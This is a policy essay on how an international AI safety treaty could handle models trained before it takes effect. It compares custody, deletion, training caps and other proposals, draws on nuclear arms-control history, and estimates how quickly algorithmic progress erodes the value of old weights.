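Capping further training is the easiest rule to add to an input limit, because inspectors will already be looking for large training runs. A ban on running old models would be much harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before each detection method fails. Satellites can usually identify a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and shows nothing unusual outside. Kimi K2.5 can run on just sixteen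 H100s. By the paper's rough estimate, about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no traceable owner. If each had the memory of an H100, they could form more than 60,000 clusters able to run K2.5.

A list of approved models can only be as reliable as the tests used to compile it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has said tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer hard questions about biology is probably no help to someone building a weapon, but that one that can answer them may not be much help either. A cautious list would therefore exclude many harmless models.

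A developer could still earn money from a model in custody. Scher and Thiergart point out that moving chips into a few buildings changes where they are but not who may own or use them, as cloud computing already shows. Customers could likewise send their questions to a model at a jointly guarded site and pay the developer. The developer would still have to let a foreign government help guard its most valuable trade secret. In the United States, the government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation, an approach Scher and colleagues suggest for chips. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property of this kind, so a company that lost its best model might claim the model's full commercial value.

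Deletion makes any hidden copy more valuable, because everyone else has lost theirs. It is also irreversible, so honest states would no longer have the model if they needed it to analyse an attack. Deletion makes most sense for the spare checkpoints of a model that is in custody, because nobody loses anything useful and thieves have fewer files to steal.

Leaving small old models alone may be the only realistic choice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that rules based on training computation give governments little control over models that people download and adapt on consumer hardware, though rules on the finished product may still apply. A clinic that diagnoses patients with an old model has to meet medical safety standards regardless of a treaty's rules on the weights.

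The most promising combination is custody for the strongest private models and continued use of public ones, with a cap on further training for both. But it would give a developer who expects to lose control of its weights a reason to publish them first. The draft agreement's article on training doesn't prohibit publishing weights, so drafters who want custody would need a ban on it that starts when negotiations begin.

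### The draft agreement's reasoning

Scher and colleagues chose to allow the use of all pre-treaty models, public or private, but cap their further training. They write that many of the weights will already be public, so it isn't feasible to stop people from using them, but it is feasible to stop large modifications.

This argument is convincing for public models, but it gives no reason to treat private ones the same way. A government can still give Anthropic an order even though anyone can download Llama 3.1. The claim about modifications also depends on their size. A run that needs thousands of chips is hard to hide, but the largest undeclared cluster could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks. DeepSeek probably trained R1-Zero with much less computation than the limit allows.

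The draft is lenient towards private models mainly because of a judgement about how dangerous they are. In its post on the FLOP thresholds, MIRI says today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", which seems to mean that they can't yet cause a catastrophe or build something that could. But the same post says that current models might be close to some dangerous capabilities, and that AI companies could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

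MIRI also calls its limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within it using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. The draft lets the director of the treaty's technical body correct some mistakes immediately, by changing the FLOP thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of banned research, if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. The director has no emergency power to order people to stop running a particular model. A drafter could easily add one, and it would be useful at least against developers and large hosts.

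### Whether the strongest models of late 2026 are safe enough

The draft's choice is sound only if no pre-treaty model can cause a catastrophe when run as is or after the modifications the agreement permits. The models must also be unable to do much of the research that would lead to a more dangerous one. Scher and colleagues accept both conditions. They would want controls on inference even for a model whose only dangerous ability was automating much of AI development, because better algorithms could make up for restricted hardware.

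MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after it wrote the post, so the models of late 2026 are among the first that the rule would have covered. The evidence on how much models help with research has changed a great deal since the post. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the agents aren't doing 46% of OpenAI's research, but they still help a lot.

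Forecasters disagree about how soon such help will amount to automation. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI able to replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. A treaty has to classify the models that exist on the day it takes effect, even if this disagreement is still unresolved.

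The evidence of direct danger is weaker. The break-in at Hugging Face and GLM-5.3's browser attacks show serious abilities, but neither is close to the catastrophe that MIRI has in mind. Biological danger is harder to judge from public evidence, because governments and companies have good reasons not to publish the most worrying results.

The draft's judgement is therefore still defensible for public models, but drafters should no longer assume it holds for the strongest private ones. Public models will catch up with today's strongest private ones. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, one that matches OpenAI's October agents could be available to anyone between February and June 2027.

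Public models of that strength would also undermine the draft's ban on AI research. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to enforce the ban partly through interviews, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviews could miss research done by a model on an undeclared cluster, because the person running the model may not be on any list of researchers.

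### How other proposals treat old models

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal with verification and set no thresholds. The other four are MIRI's draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025); *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others; and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre with technical details in its appendixes.

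| Proposal | Ban on training | Further training of an existing model | Limit on a cluster's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | No separate limit | No set limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP | Needs a licence if it raises capability | Banned above about 10,000 H100s |
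| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Added to the original model's total | Banned above about 100,000 H100s |

The proposals' two speed limits, stated in FLOP per second, would also apply to old models. They might restrain a company that wanted to run an old model at enormous scale in a single cluster, but they would do nothing about harms that need only a few copies.

Only MIRI's draft caps post-training in FLOP. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a new licence when a modification makes a model more capable. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, proposes automatic approval for models that closely resemble a licensed one and have no significant upgrade. A capability rule would catch a large improvement that took little compute, like R1-Zero. But somebody would have to test each modified version, and a person who modifies a downloaded model at home is unlikely to apply for a licence. The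 capability rule therefore works better for known companies, while the FLOP cap is easier for inspectors to check at a data centre.

Aguirre counts everything that contributed to a model, so a fine-tuned model's total includes the training of the original, and a student's total includes its teacher's. But his limit is so high that it would hardly affect existing models. The owner of Kimi K2.5 could add almost 10^27 FLOP of further training, about 10,000 times what MIRI's draft would permit. If a treaty combined Aguirre's accounting with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, any further training of K2.5 would be illegal, even a short fine-tuning run. Inspectors would also need records of each model's history, which Ansari warns people can strip or forge once the weights are public.

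Aguirre also proposes strict liability for anyone who creates or operates AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, so they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had not been careless. This could cover old models without anyone having to find every copy, but it would deter only people whom a court could identify and who had something to lose. For the most capable class of AI he would permit, Aguirre requires a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. No model with public weights could meet that standard, because whoever downloads it controls the software around it.

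Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "model locking" to prevent future models from spreading. It requires chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that nobody can run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. They cite an estimate that this would take one to five years to develop, and acknowledge that it wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model internally. It also wouldn't secure weights that already exist in readable form. Another of their proposals, "offline licensing", could affect old models indirectly. It lets a chip do only a fixed amount of computation before its owner needs a new licence, whether the chip is training a model or running one. A firmware version could be ready within a year but would be fairly easy to tamper with.

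Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier proposals, including a treaty that Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. The draft bans developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, with no exception for older ones. At the time, this would have affected few models, but it would now outlaw well over a hundred, including some that thousands of people have on their own disks. Governments could enforce such a ban against companies, but nobody could check whether everyone else had deleted their copies.

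### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Nuclear negotiators have often had to decide what to do about weapons and materials that existed before a treaty. They sometimes left out whatever they couldn't verify. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which permitted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for nearly three decades. If an AI treaty doesn't restrict inference, negotiators should expect people to make full use of that freedom too.

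The 1972 SALT I interim agreement froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Satellite images showed how many silos each country had but not how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries fitted their missiles with several. By official American estimates, the number of strategic warheads, including bombs carried by aircraft, rose between mid-1972 and the start of 1979 from about 5,700 to about 9,200 in the United States and from about 2,500 to about 5,000 in the Soviet Union. The 1991 START treaty limited warheads too, and Scher and colleagues note that it made each side phase out more than four thousand.

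A treaty that froze the number of chips and ignored post-training would repeat this mistake, because owners could make the models on those chips more capable. Adding warheads took years of factory work, and the other side could watch the flight tests. But an engineer might improve a model in a few weeks without any outward sign, and then copy the improvement to every machine that runs it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished a class of missiles. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. But the treaty let each side remove the nuclear explosive and the guidance system before destroying a missile, and the United States reused explosives from its Pershing II missiles in bombs. A developer ordered to delete a model could similarly keep the training data, the code and a large collection of the model's answers.

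These leftovers would be less useful under a cap on training than nuclear material is to a state that can still build bombs. The developer couldn't lawfully repeat a large training run, though it could use the saved answers to train a smaller student model. The comparison fails for the destruction itself. Inspectors who watched a missile burn knew there was one fewer, but watching an operator wipe a disk doesn't show them whether another disk holds a copy. The INF Treaty also allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Such checks wouldn't work for model weights, because a disk that holds them can fit in a coat pocket.

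The dispute over fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, is closest to the bargaining problem an AI treaty would face. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing more of it for weapons. The negotiating mandate agreed in 1995 left open whether a treaty should also cover existing stocks. The talks would take place in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block them since 2009. It has done so largely because a ban on new production alone would preserve India's larger stock.

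A ban on large training runs would preserve a lead in the same way. American companies have the strongest private models, so China might refuse to stop training unless the treaty also dealt with those models. But a developer can give others access to a model and still keep it, whereas a country that hands over plutonium has less of it. Negotiators could offer all members the use of sealed models through the custody site. The owner would lose its exclusive advantage, which it might value more than the file, but negotiators would at least have something to offer that nuclear negotiators lacked.

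### How old models age

A stockpile of old models matters less if new ones soon overtake it. This depends on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods and data that let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Suppose progress reduces the necessary computation by a factor of *g* each year. A new model trained at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP then catches up with an old one trained with *C* FLOP after:

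years = log(*C* ÷ 10^24) ÷ log(*g*)

Estimates of *g* differ widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual improvement, from research published in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table assumes that developers trained the old models just before the treaty, with the best methods of the time.

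| Old model's training | 3-fold progress a year | 6-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, as for Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 years | 1 year | 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 13 months |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The row for 10^26 FLOP shows that, at sixfold progress, a developer could lawfully match such a model in under three years, after which the old weights would no longer give their holders an advantage.

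This would do little to reassure a drafter, because the new models would keep improving. After five years at the same rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as one of nearly 8 × 10^27 today. In about three and a half years, even a run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, would match K2.5. To hold capability constant, the treaty's technical body would have to divide its limits by six every year. Within three years, the ban would cover runs that the draft now lets anyone do without permission. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

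Algorithmic progress might also be slower under a treaty, because laboratories that can't run large experiments would presumably find fewer improvements. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, but he also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Measurements at the frontier may therefore overstate the gains available below a cap.

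MIRI's draft restricts research because Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady annual gains. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. If the restrictions stopped all progress, *g* would be 1 and new models trained within the limit would never catch up. If they slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, overtaking a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take more than eleven years.

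If a treaty restricted research effectively, the strongest old weights would remain at the frontier for a decade or longer. Their owners would have an advantage that no competitor could lawfully match, and a stolen copy would stay valuable for as long as the thief kept it. The better a treaty restricts research, the more it needs a strict rule for the strongest private models. A drafter who expects research to continue can set a looser rule for old weights, but will have to keep lowering the limits on new ones.

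### Preparing for models that nobody can withdraw

Some researchers would put less effort into stopping capabilities from spreading and more into preparing for their spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to contain each capability as it gets cheaper to reproduce. She suggests preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading developer first demonstrates a capability and when many people have it.

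*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues (2024), describes three ways society can use that time. It can make a harmful use less likely, block the harm when somebody tries it, or limit the damage afterwards. GLM-5.3, for example, can turn published browser fixes into attacks, and people can defend against this without finding any copy of the model. A browser company could delay publishing the details of a fix until most users have installed it, and could make updates automatic so that fewer people are exposed. Businesses could keep offline backups in case an attack succeeds anyway.

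The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a buffer of roughly four to eight months. That is long enough for a software company to fix a serious flaw, which can take days, but too short to develop a vaccine, which takes years. To protect people from a new virus, defenders would have to begin long before any model could help design one, using measures that work against many diseases, such as better masks and ventilation.

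Scher and colleagues reply that AI will probably enable at least one attack that is cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against, and they name biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a dangerous period first. For instance, it may be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but models able to attack them could arrive before that work is finished.

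This is a strong objection to relying on adaptation while developers keep building more powerful models, but a much weaker one to adapting to models that already exist. Defenders can download the same weights as an attacker and find out what the model can do, and a cap on training would slow the growth of the threat. Post-training and better tools would still change the threat, so defenders would have to repeat their tests. If a public model already makes some attack possible, defence is the main protection left, because no treaty rule can withdraw its weights.

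### Delaying stronger successors

Delaying the next model can give defenders more time and leave fewer dangerous models for a treaty to deal with. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes American legislation that would require such a delay. A developer that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Developers would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company, and the government could block a risky training run. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the leading companies it is meant to restrain.

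The more often the wait applied, the more it would slow progress. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months and needed each one to start work on the next, the cycle would lengthen to eight or nine months. Sixty days is enough time to test a model thoroughly and repair many of the software flaws it can find, but far too little to develop a vaccine. The new model's weights would exist throughout the wait, so the delay would achieve little if somebody stole them in the first week.

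An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A few waits of 60 to 90 days could use up a lead of that size, which gives American companies a reason to want China to adopt the same rule. This would be a modest request compared with a ban on large training runs, but each country would need a way to check that the other's laboratories were waiting.

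The main argument for delay is that holding back a harmless model for three months deprives people of its benefits only for that time, while a government that allows the release of a catastrophically dangerous one may be unable to undo the mistake. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how reversible they are. He considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, because its leaders can change their minds, but rates the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. The weakness of this argument is that it can justify delay at any time, since Barnett also says that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Amodei's wait is less open to that objection because it has a fixed end.

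Once negotiations begin, a company that expects a ban on large training runs has a strong reason to complete one more before the deadline, because the draft agreement lets people keep running any model finished before it enters into force. That last model could be the most dangerous in existence. Drafters can reduce this incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off, such as the day the talks are announced, and requiring any model finished after that date that is more capable than earlier ones to go straight into custody.
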